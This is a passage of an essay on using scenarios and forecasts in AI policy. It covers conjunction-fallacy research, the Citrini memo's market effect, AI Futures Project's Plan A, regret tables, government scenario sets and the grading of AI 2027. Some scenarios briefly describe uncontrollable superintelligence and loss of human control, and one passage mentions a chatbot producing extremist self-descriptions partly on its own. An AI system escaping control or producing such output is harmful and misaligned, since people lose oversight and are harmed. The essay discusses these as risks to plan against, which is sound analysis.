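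The story's finish date is too early because a delay adds two years to a stage, while no stage can take less than the one year the writer assumes. If each stage had a 60 per cent chance of taking three years and a 40 per cent chance of taking one, the modal path would give a date that is too late instead. The error also depends on the stages being independent. If one cause, such as a government opposed to the idea, would slow all five stages or none, the service has a 60 per cent chance of finishing in year 5, and the writer's date is a good one. So before trusting a date from a forward-written story, a planner should ask how far each stage could overrun and whether the same problem would delay several of them.

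### A cause makes an event seem likelier

Psychologists have known for decades that good stories lead people to break the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The geometric mean estimates were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the flood caused by an earthquake, although the first event includes the second.

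They repeated the experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

| Event in 1983 | Estimate for the event alone | Estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |

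Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Adding the higher oil price had a smaller effect, and the researchers suspected this was because a fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with, so the result can't be explained by people taking "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion.

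Another experiment tested whether the causal link was responsible. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey, and asked which was more probable, that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second, presumably because age helps to explain heart attacks. When the second option was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G. was over 55, only 29 per cent made the mistake of choosing it.

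Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the event, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have come to mind unprompted. Scenario writers look for causes of this kind to make their scenarios coherent, but these causes also lead readers to overestimate how likely the scenarios are.

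The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of the probability of a single case. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that judgements of frequency can also contain large, systematic errors. Some support comes from their earlier work, in which they asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group. Rewording a question may help, but a planner shouldn't rely on it to stop a good story from seeming more likely than it is.

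### Imagining one future, and imagining several

Simply imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory.

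Writing several scenarios as a remedy can lead people to overestimate the probability of each one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long studies of expert forecasts, ran scenario exercises on the future of Canada and described them in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The outcomes were mutually exclusive, since Quebec could not both leave the country and stay. Yet after experts had worked through detailed stories for the different outcomes, their probabilities added up to more than one. Each story had raised the experts' estimate for its outcome, and they had not lowered their other estimates to compensate. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible.

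Planners can at least correct probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose a workshop gives its four scenarios probabilities of 40, 35, 30 and 25 per cent. These add up to 130, and dividing each by 1.3 gives 31, 27, 23 and 19. Even these are too high, because they leave no room for a future that nobody in the workshop thought of. If the planners reserve 20 per cent for that, the four fall to about 25, 22, 18 and 15. The planners can't tell from this calculation which of the original numbers was most inflated, so they should still argue about each one.

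Scenarios can also correct people's usual overconfidence in their estimates. When people give a range that they are 90 per cent certain contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it far more than one time in ten. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios.

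A court planner might expect between 90,000 and 120,000 claims in 2032. After reading one scenario in which AI drafts claims and another in which disputes go to arbitration, she might widen her range to between 80,000 and 250,000. That is an improvement if her original range was too narrow, as it probably was. If she had read only the scenario in which AI drafts claims, she might have moved the whole range upwards instead of widening it.

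The experiments do not show which answers were wrong. The forecasters in Istanbul contradicted one another, but perhaps 0.47 per cent was a sensible estimate for a break in relations, and the group that said 0.14 per cent had overlooked a danger in Poland that the scenario brought to mind for the other group. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they objected to using them as the main way of judging how likely something is.

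A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, but it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. If a plan has ten steps that are each 95 per cent certain, it has about a 60 per cent chance of working. The remaining 40 per cent is spread over ten possible breakdowns, each with at most a 5 per cent chance of being the one that stops the plan. Success makes a good story and no single failure does, so people who judge likelihood by stories will be too confident in the plan.

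### The Citrini memo

In February 2026 a scenario about AI seems to have helped move share prices. Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI agents have taken over much white-collar work, the people who lost their jobs spend less, and companies respond by cutting more staff and buying more AI. Unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38 per cent. The preface describes the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction".

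The essay came out on a Sunday. The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and a fund of software companies fell 4.8 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Hit by AI-Disruption Fears as IBM Tumbles*. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The essay was only partly responsible for the falls in share prices. Investors were also reacting to a new 15 per cent tariff on American imports, and IBM's 13 per cent fall followed Anthropic's announcement about modernising old software that runs on IBM computers. The clearest sign of the essay's influence is that the food delivery company DoorDash and American Express each lost more than 6.5 per cent, because the essay had described trouble for delivery and card companies in particular.

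Investors may have mistaken a scenario for a forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, thought a hypothetical story on a blog "risked mutating into fact" as it spread between investors. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities mocked its readers for the same reason. He wrote that economists struggle to predict employment two months ahead, yet people apparently felt able to infer the destruction of jobs over several years from the story.

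The fall in the index is weak evidence for this. If investors thought a 38 per cent crash had become 2.6 percentage points more likely, that alone would justify a fall of about 1 per cent (0.026 × 38), ignoring how far off the crash was. An investor who moved from 3 to 5.6 per cent after reading the essay would still think it very probably wrong. As with Poland, readers may have noticed a real danger for the first time or only been impressed by a good story, and the fall in share prices would look the same either way.

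The essay was also less coherent than its detail suggested. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* objected that if AI produces enormous output, somebody must be buying it, since output equals spending in the national accounts. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly argued that AI companies can't earn billions from a flood of goods that hardly anyone can afford. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a report in which Flight argues that the story works only if wages collapse and the owners of AI spend none of their profits. Flight adds a constraint that the story left out. If companies replaced staff as fast as the story describes, demand for computing would push up its cost until people were cheaper for some tasks.

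These objections are strong against a scenario in which production rises while total spending collapses, but weaker against less dramatic versions. Lichtenberg also reports a reply based on the "Engels' pause", a period around 1800 when British output per person grew while wages stagnated, which could happen again without breaking any rule of accounting. Flight's figure, an 11 per cent rise in job advertisements for software engineers over a year, describes early 2026 and can't show what will happen by 2028. A delivery company could also lose its profits to AI agents that compare prices even if the wider economy did well. Investors who rejected the whole memo because of its weakest claim would have made a mistake too, because, by the conjunction rule, each separate claim is at least as likely as the complete story.

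Alap Shah, who co-wrote the essay, told Bloomberg that the market's reaction was "definitely larger than we expected". Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reports that he also predicted that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5 per cent over the next 18 months. Readers can check that against the figures for August 2027, although the word "could", without a probability, makes it hard to prove him wrong. If the essay had included a few claims like this on its first page, with a probability for each, readers would have had a better basis for trading than a description of 2028.

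### Uses that don't require a likely story

A defender of detailed scenarios can accept the arithmetic and reply that any complete history of the next five years is extremely unlikely, including the one that will happen. On this view, a scenario is one sample from a distribution of possible futures, and readers learn from it as they would from meeting one patient with a disease. That patient's exact history will never recur, but it shows how symptoms, treatment and family life affect one another, which a table of averages does not show.

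The defence is sound if the writer draws a sample. In the prescribing example, most random draws contain at least two three-year stages and end in year 9 or later. Any particular path to year 9 has a 3.5 per cent chance, compared with 8 per cent for the most likely path, but it gives the health service a much better idea of how long to wait. A writer who wants a typical story should therefore let chance decide at the main branches. For a branch with a 40 per cent probability, she can roll a ten-sided die and take that branch on a roll of 1 to 4. Ten quick outlines made this way would also show her how much the endings vary before she spends weeks developing one.

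Writers who choose the likeliest or the most dramatic step each time are doing something else, and they should tell readers which.

A scenario can also test whether any path to an outcome exists. If an official claims that AI could not possibly increase the number of court hearings, one coherent story in which it does refutes the claim, even if the story has only a 1 per cent probability. Failure to write a plausible path is weaker evidence that none exists, because the group may have found a real obstacle or may have run out of ideas. AI systems have already done several things that few people had a plausible story for beforehand. Finding one path also does not show that the outcome deserves much money or attention, which depends on the combined probability of all the paths to it and how much harm it would do.

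### Putting numbers on a story

Authors can keep the advantages of a story and still tell readers how much to believe. They need probabilities at the main branches and for a few claims that somebody can check, along with a plain statement of which details are only illustrative. The court service might annotate its episode about the trial of AI representation like this, with invented figures:

| In the episode | Note for the reader |
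|---|---|
| Small claims have risen sharply since 2026 | Forecast: 45% that they at least double by the end of 2029 |
| The minister starts a trial of AI representation | Forecast: by the end of 2030, 35% if claims have doubled and 10% if they haven't |
| Lawyers go to court to stop it | Forecast: 80% if the trial starts |
| It begins in May, in six courts | Illustrative: another month or ten courts would do as well |

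The forecasts are less specific than the story. Claims triple in the episode, but a forecast of exactly that increase would almost certainly be wrong for reasons that don't matter to the plan.

With these figures, the chance that claims double, the trial starts and the lawyers sue is 0.45 × 0.35 × 0.8, or about 13 per cent. The chance of a trial by any route is higher, at (0.45 × 0.35) + (0.55 × 0.10), or about 21 per cent. Readers who only want to know whether to prepare for a trial need the second number, which they could not have worked out from the story.

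The service should also publish a contrasting path, such as one where claims hardly rise because companies send small disputes to private arbitrators. It should be about as long as the first and name as many actors. If the first path gets ten pages and the alternative gets one line, readers will picture the first and forget the alternative, and Carroll's experiment suggests they would then expect the future they had pictured.

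In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners would write several distinct futures, derive a cluster of near-term questions from each, and put these to skilled forecasters. The answers would help show which future is becoming more likely.

A useful question has an answer that differs between scenarios, comes soon and leaves no room for dispute. "Will AI get cheaper?" fails, because it does so in every scenario. Suppose the court service gives equal weight to two futures, one in which claims flood the courts and one in which they go to arbitration. It asks whether, by the end of 2027, any of the country's five largest lenders will have a standard contract that sends disputes to an AI-run arbitrator. The planners think this has a 70 per cent chance in the arbitration future and a 20 per cent chance in the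 other. If it happens, the weight on arbitration rises to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78 per cent

If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or 27 per cent.

The planners can check their assumptions against forecasts before the deadline. With equal weights, their figures imply a 45 per cent chance that a lender makes the change. If good forecasters say 60 per cent, the planners are probably giving arbitration too little weight, or they have misjudged how readily lenders would adopt it in one of the two futures.

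The answer to a single question can be misleading, since a lender might change its contracts for an unrelated reason, so Scoblic and Tetlock want planners to ask clusters of questions. The probabilities of 70 and 20 per cent are also judgements, and experts who disagree about the future may disagree about these too. The proposal works best for scenarios that diverge early. If two scenarios are identical until 2030, no question about 2027 can distinguish them, and the planners have to keep both.

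## Testing plans against scenarios

A planner can use even a very unlikely scenario to find weak points in a plan. For example, a scenario in which debt collectors flood six trial courts with claims in one quarter could reveal problems with a seemingly simple plan to let AI systems represent people in small claims cases there.

### Scenario scrutiny

In October 2025 the forecasters behind *AI 2027* published *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which challenges everyone with a plan for advanced AI to test it this way. The proposer tries to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. Even a one-page scenario is better than none. She also asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever serves its interests best, given its constraints and what the others are doing, and she has to explain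 any exceptions. Critics can then ask "what if" questions, such as what happens if AI is harder to control than she expects, or if the head of a leading company secretly wants to be a dictator.

The essay gives six examples of proposals that run into trouble.

| Weak point | Proposal | Problem that appears in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fine words without content | Democratic, multinational development of AGI | The proposer may not know who would do what |
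| Bad analogy | Retrain workers, as after earlier waves of automation | AI can do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beat China to AGI | Nobody has decided what to do with the lead |
| Ignored incentives | Sign an international safety agreement | Countries that want to race look for ways out of it |
| Contradiction | Pause before AI outperforms the best programmers | Much of the technology for checking compliance doesn't exist yet |
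| Missing the main problem | Make developers liable for harm | A company must decide whether to keep using an AI it can't trust while a rival is two months behind |

Government retraining made sense after earlier waves of automation because workers moved into new kinds of jobs. But if AI does all office work, the scenario writer has to decide where the office workers go, perhaps into jobs as electricians or carers. She then has to estimate how many such jobs there are, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do them. AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad proposal, but that follows only if AI takes over nearly all work, and quickly. If it takes over half of office work by 2035, retraining might do a lot of good.

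The liability example depends on its scenario in the same way. A supporter of liability may be worried mainly about criminals misusing AI, and in that future courts can still make the developer pay. AI Futures Project accepts this reply and agrees that a small measure doesn't have to solve the whole problem. It suggests writing a future in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how far that future departs from the main scenario.

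Passing the test doesn't make a plan good, just as submitting the required drawings and cost estimates doesn't guarantee a builder the contract.

### Leaders who ignore their interests

One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails with a leader like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seem to follow ego or whim more than national interest. The reader was sure that American policy would change if Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, even though neither country's interests would have changed.

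A reply in the comments published by AI Futures Project concedes that the world isn't really in equilibrium but defends the question as a sanity check. A plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor behaves against its incentives, but it may still be viable if the planner can explain why the actor will probably do so.

The equilibrium test can catch plans that depend on irrational behaviour, but it would pass plans that depend on everyone staying rational for years. A planner can test for this second weakness by adding an irrational reaction to the scenario, such as one president taking offence at an insult and refusing to speak to the other for three months. If a treaty would collapse as a result, it needs inspectors who can keep working without the presidents.

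Another commenter wanted scenarios to show who has the authority to act. A scenario in which "the world" pauses AI development leaves out who may order a pause, who could overrule the order, and who would obey without being forced to.

### What became of the promised scenario

The October essay announced another scenario, about how the American government should act, and a "policy playbook" to argue for its recommendations. AI Futures Project published the scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. The playbook seems to have become a series of supplements on subjects including verification, transparency, security and covert AI projects. In their announcement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list.

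In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main means of delay as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

Kokotajlo described the mechanism to Lawfare in August 2026. New chips go to two kinds of data centre. In the first, companies do research and train models while monitors from several countries log and publish everything. The second only serves customers, whose questions stay private, and slow connections between its chips make it very inefficient for training.

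The scenario contrasts this plan with four others. In Plan D, the United States races at full speed. In Plan C, it slows down by a few months while keeping its lead. In Plan B, it does the same but also holds China back, by sabotage if necessary. In Plan S, it agrees with China to shut development down.

Writing the story led the writers to change their plan. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI outperformed the best programmers, but noticed that neither side would have a reliable way to check on the other. They therefore added a crash programme for verification technology to an earlier chapter, and they say this changed their policy priorities. This is only their own account, but it describes the kind of benefit that scenario planning is meant to provide.

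Other problems are harder to fix. Tom Davidson of Forethought worries that countries would build data centres while the deal lasted, then use them to race faster if it broke down. He calls these data centres "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing makes AI research about three times faster. A hundred times as much would then make it about nine times faster, so a final stage that would have taken a year would take about six weeks. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the new data centres are destroyed if the deal fails. Testing that answer still requires a scenario in which a president decides, during a crisis, whether to fire missiles at a data centre.

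Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would be easier to achieve first and would make the deal more likely.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario simply assumes the government does what he and his colleagues recommend. It can therefore show what might follow if a government adopted Plan A, but not whether one would. Semafor's *View* compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. A reader of the team's announcement pointed out that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which he thought voters might welcome. His objection fairly applies the team's own question about incentives. By 2028 in the story, AI dominates the presidential election, so a candidate has an obvious reason to promise a takeover.

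Thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other objections. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, finds it hard to tell which parts of the story are aims and which are there for realism. Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates them. Thezvi thinks any story has to balance hope and realism. But readers can't judge a test without knowing what is being tested, so it would help to label each episode in the story itself as a policy, a predicted consequence or background.

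In *Plan A*, a follow-up on further research, Larsen (2026) writes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. These would be hard to compare if each author chose a future that suited their own plan, so a fair comparison has to test every plan against the same set of futures.

### A regret table

Suppose a ministry wants to test three plans against three scenarios. It can wait, prepare in stages, or prepare for everything at once. In the scenarios, AI progress plateaus, continues steadily, or becomes rapid. The ministry scores how well each plan would turn out in each scenario.

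A plan's *regret* in a scenario is the best score any plan gets there minus the plan's own score. In a plateau, waiting gets the best score, 10, and staged preparation gets 5, so the regret of staged preparation is 5. The table shows invented scores, with the regrets in brackets.

| Plan | Plateau | Steady | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | −30 (38) | 38 |
| Staged preparation | 5 (5) | 6 (0) | 0 (8) | 8 |
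| All-out preparation | 0 (10) | 5 (1) | 8 (0) | 10 |

The *minimax regret* rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged preparation. The rule is attractive because the ministry can use it without first agreeing on probabilities.

The choice of scenarios can decide the result. If the ministry leaves out rapid progress because it seems far-fetched, the largest regrets become 4, 5 and 10, and waiting becomes the preferred option.

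The scores are guesses, so the planners should check how far each can move, with the others unchanged, before another plan wins.

| Score | Now | Another plan wins if it | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged preparation in rapid progress | 0 | falls below −2 | All-out |
| All-out preparation in a plateau | 0 | rises above 2 | All-out |
| All-out preparation in rapid progress | 8 | rises above 10 | All-out |
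| Waiting in a plateau | 10 | falls below 8 | All-out |
| Staged preparation in a plateau | 5 | falls below 0 | All-out |
| Waiting in rapid progress | −30 | rises above 0 | Waiting |

Changing the −30 to −5 or −300 would not change the choice, though it will probably cause the longest argument in the meeting. The planners would do better to discuss what all-out preparation would be worth if AI progress stopped. If half of the new equipment would be useful anyway, a score of 3 might be more accurate than 0, and all-out preparation would then be the better choice.

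Under this rule, removing the lowest-ranked plan can also change which of the others wins. Suppose parliament forbids waiting, which came last. The best score in a plateau is now 5, so the largest regret for all-out preparation falls from 10 to 5. The largest regret for staged preparation stays at 8, so all-out preparation wins. Critics of the rule object that removing a plan nobody was going to choose should not change the choice between the other two.

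Using probabilities, where planners have them, can also change which plan scores best. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the average scores are −6 for waiting, 3.7 for staged preparation and 4.3 for all-out preparation. If the chances are 30 per cent for a plateau, 50 for steady progress and 20 for rapid progress, staged preparation again scores higher than all-out preparation, at 4.5 against 4.1. The table is therefore better evidence against waiting than it is for how much to prepare.

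In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want every measure to have low costs or clear benefits even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. This criterion limits regret in the plateau scenario but not in the rapid one, where a low-cost measure may turn out to be far too small.

### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Three scenarios may all miss the conditions that would ruin a plan. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *Robust Decision Making* to search for those conditions by computer (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, 2003). Analysts run a plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions. They mark the runs in which the plan fails, and a program looks for a simple description of what those runs have in common. The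 planners then change the plan and test it again.

Most scenario planners write the futures first and test the plan afterwards. This method tests the plan first, and the description of the conditions under which it fails becomes the scenario. For example, when Lempert's group studied the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California, they found it was vulnerable to a combination of three conditions: less rain, a larger effect of climate change on imported water, and less rainwater seeping into the ground.

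A small version for the court service needs only a spreadsheet. Suppose the service plans for 40,000 hearings a year. Claims could number 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000. Defendants could contest 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of them, and private arbitrators could take none, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the contested cases. That makes 64 futures. In each one,

hearings = claims × share contested × (1 − share taken by arbitrators)

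The plan fails in the 20 futures that need more than 40,000 hearings. Most of these meet three conditions: claims at least double from 100,000, defendants contest at least 20 per cent, and arbitrators take no more than a quarter. Eighteen futures meet all three, and the plan fails in 16 of them, or 89 per cent (the *density* of the conditions). Those 16 make up 80 per cent of all the failures (the *coverage*). Raising capacity to 60,000 hearings would cut the failures from 20 to 11.

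Twenty failures in 64 futures do not mean a 31 per cent chance of failure, because nobody has claimed the futures are equally likely. The search is also only as reliable as the model. If AI-written arguments made each hearing twice as long, the court would run out of judges in some futures that are marked as safe in the spreadsheet. This is a serious limit for AI policy, because no model of how AI capabilities affect society has a track record like those of river and rainfall models.

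### How governments use scenario sets

The Government Office for Science left any UK government policy action out of its 2030 scenarios so that officials can add a policy to each one and see what it changes. If the scenarios already included a retraining programme, a department testing its own programme on them would count some of the benefits twice.

Leaving out the government's response makes the scenarios less realistic, because a real government is unlikely to let unemployment rise for four years without acting. Officials should therefore use them as a baseline for comparison, like the untreated group in a medical trial, and not as forecasts of Britain in 2030. A department also has to account for what other departments will do, since a retraining programme would work differently if the treasury taxed AI at the same time.

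The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to contain elements of each. A regret table treats its columns as separate futures, so a department that builds one from these scenarios should add a few mixtures, such as the cheap open-weight models of one scenario combined with the greater international cooperation of another.

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers European governments twenty policy options meant to be robust across the Centre's five scenarios. It warns that betting heavily on one outcome would leave governments unprepared for the others.

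Canada's national security scenarios concentrate on extreme futures. They come from a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, attended by about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes three uncertainties behind the scenarios: how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier.

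| Scenario for 2030 | AI systems | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
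| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

Three of CIGI's five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030. The workshop chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, so three in five is not an estimate of its likelihood. The British office asks departments to bring their own policies, whereas CIGI's table already pairs each scenario with a response. Readers of the table still have to test each response against the other four scenarios.

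The first two responses are in tension. Promoting adoption makes sense if AI stalls, but in the second scenario it could speed up the loss of human control over decisions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report recommendations for both. Governments would encourage the use of reliable AI, but also identify areas where they may need to limit it, such as nuclear missile launch, or cap the share of certain tasks that AI may do.

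Canada can't produce an agreement between the United States and China, so international cooperation is a less robust choice than its appearance in the other three responses suggests. The report suggests that if the AI powers refuse to cooperate for now, other governments should lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later.

### Signposts

A staged plan needs a way to decide when the next stage begins. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* urges governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections that can inform decisions. *Signposts*, which are observable events chosen in advance to show which scenario the world is moving towards, help planners decide when to start the next stage.

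The safest way to choose a signpost is to count backwards from the action it should trigger. Suppose new courtrooms take two years to build, and the present ones can handle 50 per cent more claims than they get today. If claims start to grow by 40 per cent a year, the courts will be full in a little over 14 months. A planner who waits until claims have risen by 20 per cent will have about eight months left. Even courtrooms ordered on the first day would be finished too late, so the court's own statistics can't be the signpost for new buildings.

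The service needs either an earlier sign or a faster action.

| Signpost | Prepared action | Time the action takes |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the five largest debt collectors order AI systems that draft claims | Reserve sites and finish the plans for new courtrooms | 24 months until they open |
| Any firm files ten times as many claims in a quarter as it did a year earlier | Limit the number of claims a firm may file each month | 3 months, if parliament has already granted the power |
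| Claims rise 20 per cent in a year | Bring back retired judges and hold hearings by video | 4 months |

Each action needs an owner, a budget and legal authority before the signpost appears. Otherwise the sign only starts a discussion.

Early signs are less certain, so they should trigger cheap actions. If reserving a site costs £1 million and lacking one in a flood would cost £10 million, the reservation is worth making once the chance of a flood passes 10 per cent, assuming it prevents the whole loss. Construction costs far more, so it should wait for stronger evidence.

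Signposts for AI itself are harder to see in time. Fist and colleagues propose thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed one, government incentives would push it to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They argue that governments can respond this way only if they prepare now. The first signs would also appear inside companies, perhaps months before any product reached the public, which supports their recommendations to give governments and the public a better view of automated AI research.

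How often officials check signposts also matters. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews. Officials could find that a signpost has not been reached at one review and that it is too late to act by the next.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Experiments suggest that scenario planning changes what people choose, but there is little evidence about how those choices turn out. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with more traditional planning tools in an experiment with 252 management students. They measured the quality of decisions and *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, people may support a plan described as saving 70 out of 100 jobs but reject the same plan when it is described as losing 30.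 Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved the decisions. But the students were working on an exercise, so the study couldn't show whether their choices would have turned out well years later.

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), by Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, reports field experiments in which transport experts judged long-term investments before and after using scenarios. A single scenario moved the experts towards investments that did well in it and away from those that did badly. After working with several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

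The effect of a single scenario should worry anyone who briefs a minister with *AI 2027* alone. The preference for flexibility is more encouraging, but flexibility costs money, and the experiments did not track the investments to see whether flexibility was worth the money. In the regret table, the flexible plan is best if progress is steady, but some other plan does better in each of the other two scenarios.

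Neither study was about AI, where the range of outcomes is much wider than for freight or an ordinary business. Comparing organisations that use scenarios with those that don't wouldn't show whether scenarios help, because well-run organisations may be more likely to use them.

The court service could run its own experiment with 40 officials. It could give a random half the scenario set and the rest an ordinary briefing with the same facts, then ask everyone to choose a plan and give a range for the number of claims in 2032. It would learn within a day whether the scenarios changed the choices. In 2032 it could check whose ranges contained the true number, but it would have seen only one future, and a reckless plan might have succeeded in it by luck.

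## Scoring published scenarios against events

The court service could not check its officials' ranges until 2032, but several published AI scenarios cover years that have already passed. Scoring them fairly takes care, because a reader who knows what happened will notice the sentences that came true and skip the rest.

### How to score a scenario

Before looking up any results, a scorer lists every claim that events could contradict and writes a rule for deciding each one. The rules have to be precise. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, excluding any that users deliberately prompted. That July, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting and partly on its own, and the forecasters could not say how far this should count. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's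 forecasts of the same name, at least lists what would lead the scorer to change each grade.

Forecasts need separate scores for timing and direction. In 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The report recorded a miss, but the prediction later came true. A forecast that is too early can still help a planner decide whether to prepare at all, but a planner ordering courtrooms needs the right date. The report has also predicted the right trend but named the wrong company, as in a forecast about Apple and AI that runs on users' own devices.

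A correct claim deserves little credit if a simple trend would have produced it. In February 2025 the best 50 per cent time horizon was 60 minutes. Doubling every seven months, roughly the long-run rate, would have brought it to about 2 hours 25 minutes by November, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 4 hours 45 minutes. The actual figure was 5 hours 20 minutes. A scenario that predicted this would have been much more accurate than the long-run trend, but only slightly more accurate than a trend drawn through the newest models.

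Finally, the scorer lists the period's most important events and marks those the scenario left out, because checking only the scenario's claims would miss them.

### AI 2027 at about three-quarters speed

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction they estimated a *pace of progress*, where 1 means that reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For example, the story's leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, between two and three months after the start. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly 0.4. (They put it at 0.44.)

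| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Pace in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind, with a fifth of the predicted gain |
| 80 per cent time horizon | A curve that bends upwards | Close to the model's central path | 1.04, or 0.66 against the published graph |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
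| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A steady rise | A similar rise from a lower start | 0.17 |

The time horizon gets two grades, one against the published graph, which contained a mistake, and one against the path the authors meant to draw. A strict scorer would use the first, 0.66, because readers saw the published graph.

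The 0.17 is easy to misread because the pace can be low even when progress matches the forecast. Suppose forecasters believe AI speeds up research by 30 per cent and expect 50 per cent a year later. They then learn that the true figure was 13 per cent at the start and is now 33 per cent. It rose by the predicted 20 points, but it is only 3 points above their original starting estimate, which gives a pace of 0.15. Kokotajlo explained on the blog Second Thoughts that something like this had happened. In the same discussion, Lifland described the figure as progress 17 per cent *slower* than predicted, which would be a pace of 0.83, so the authors have not explained it consistently.

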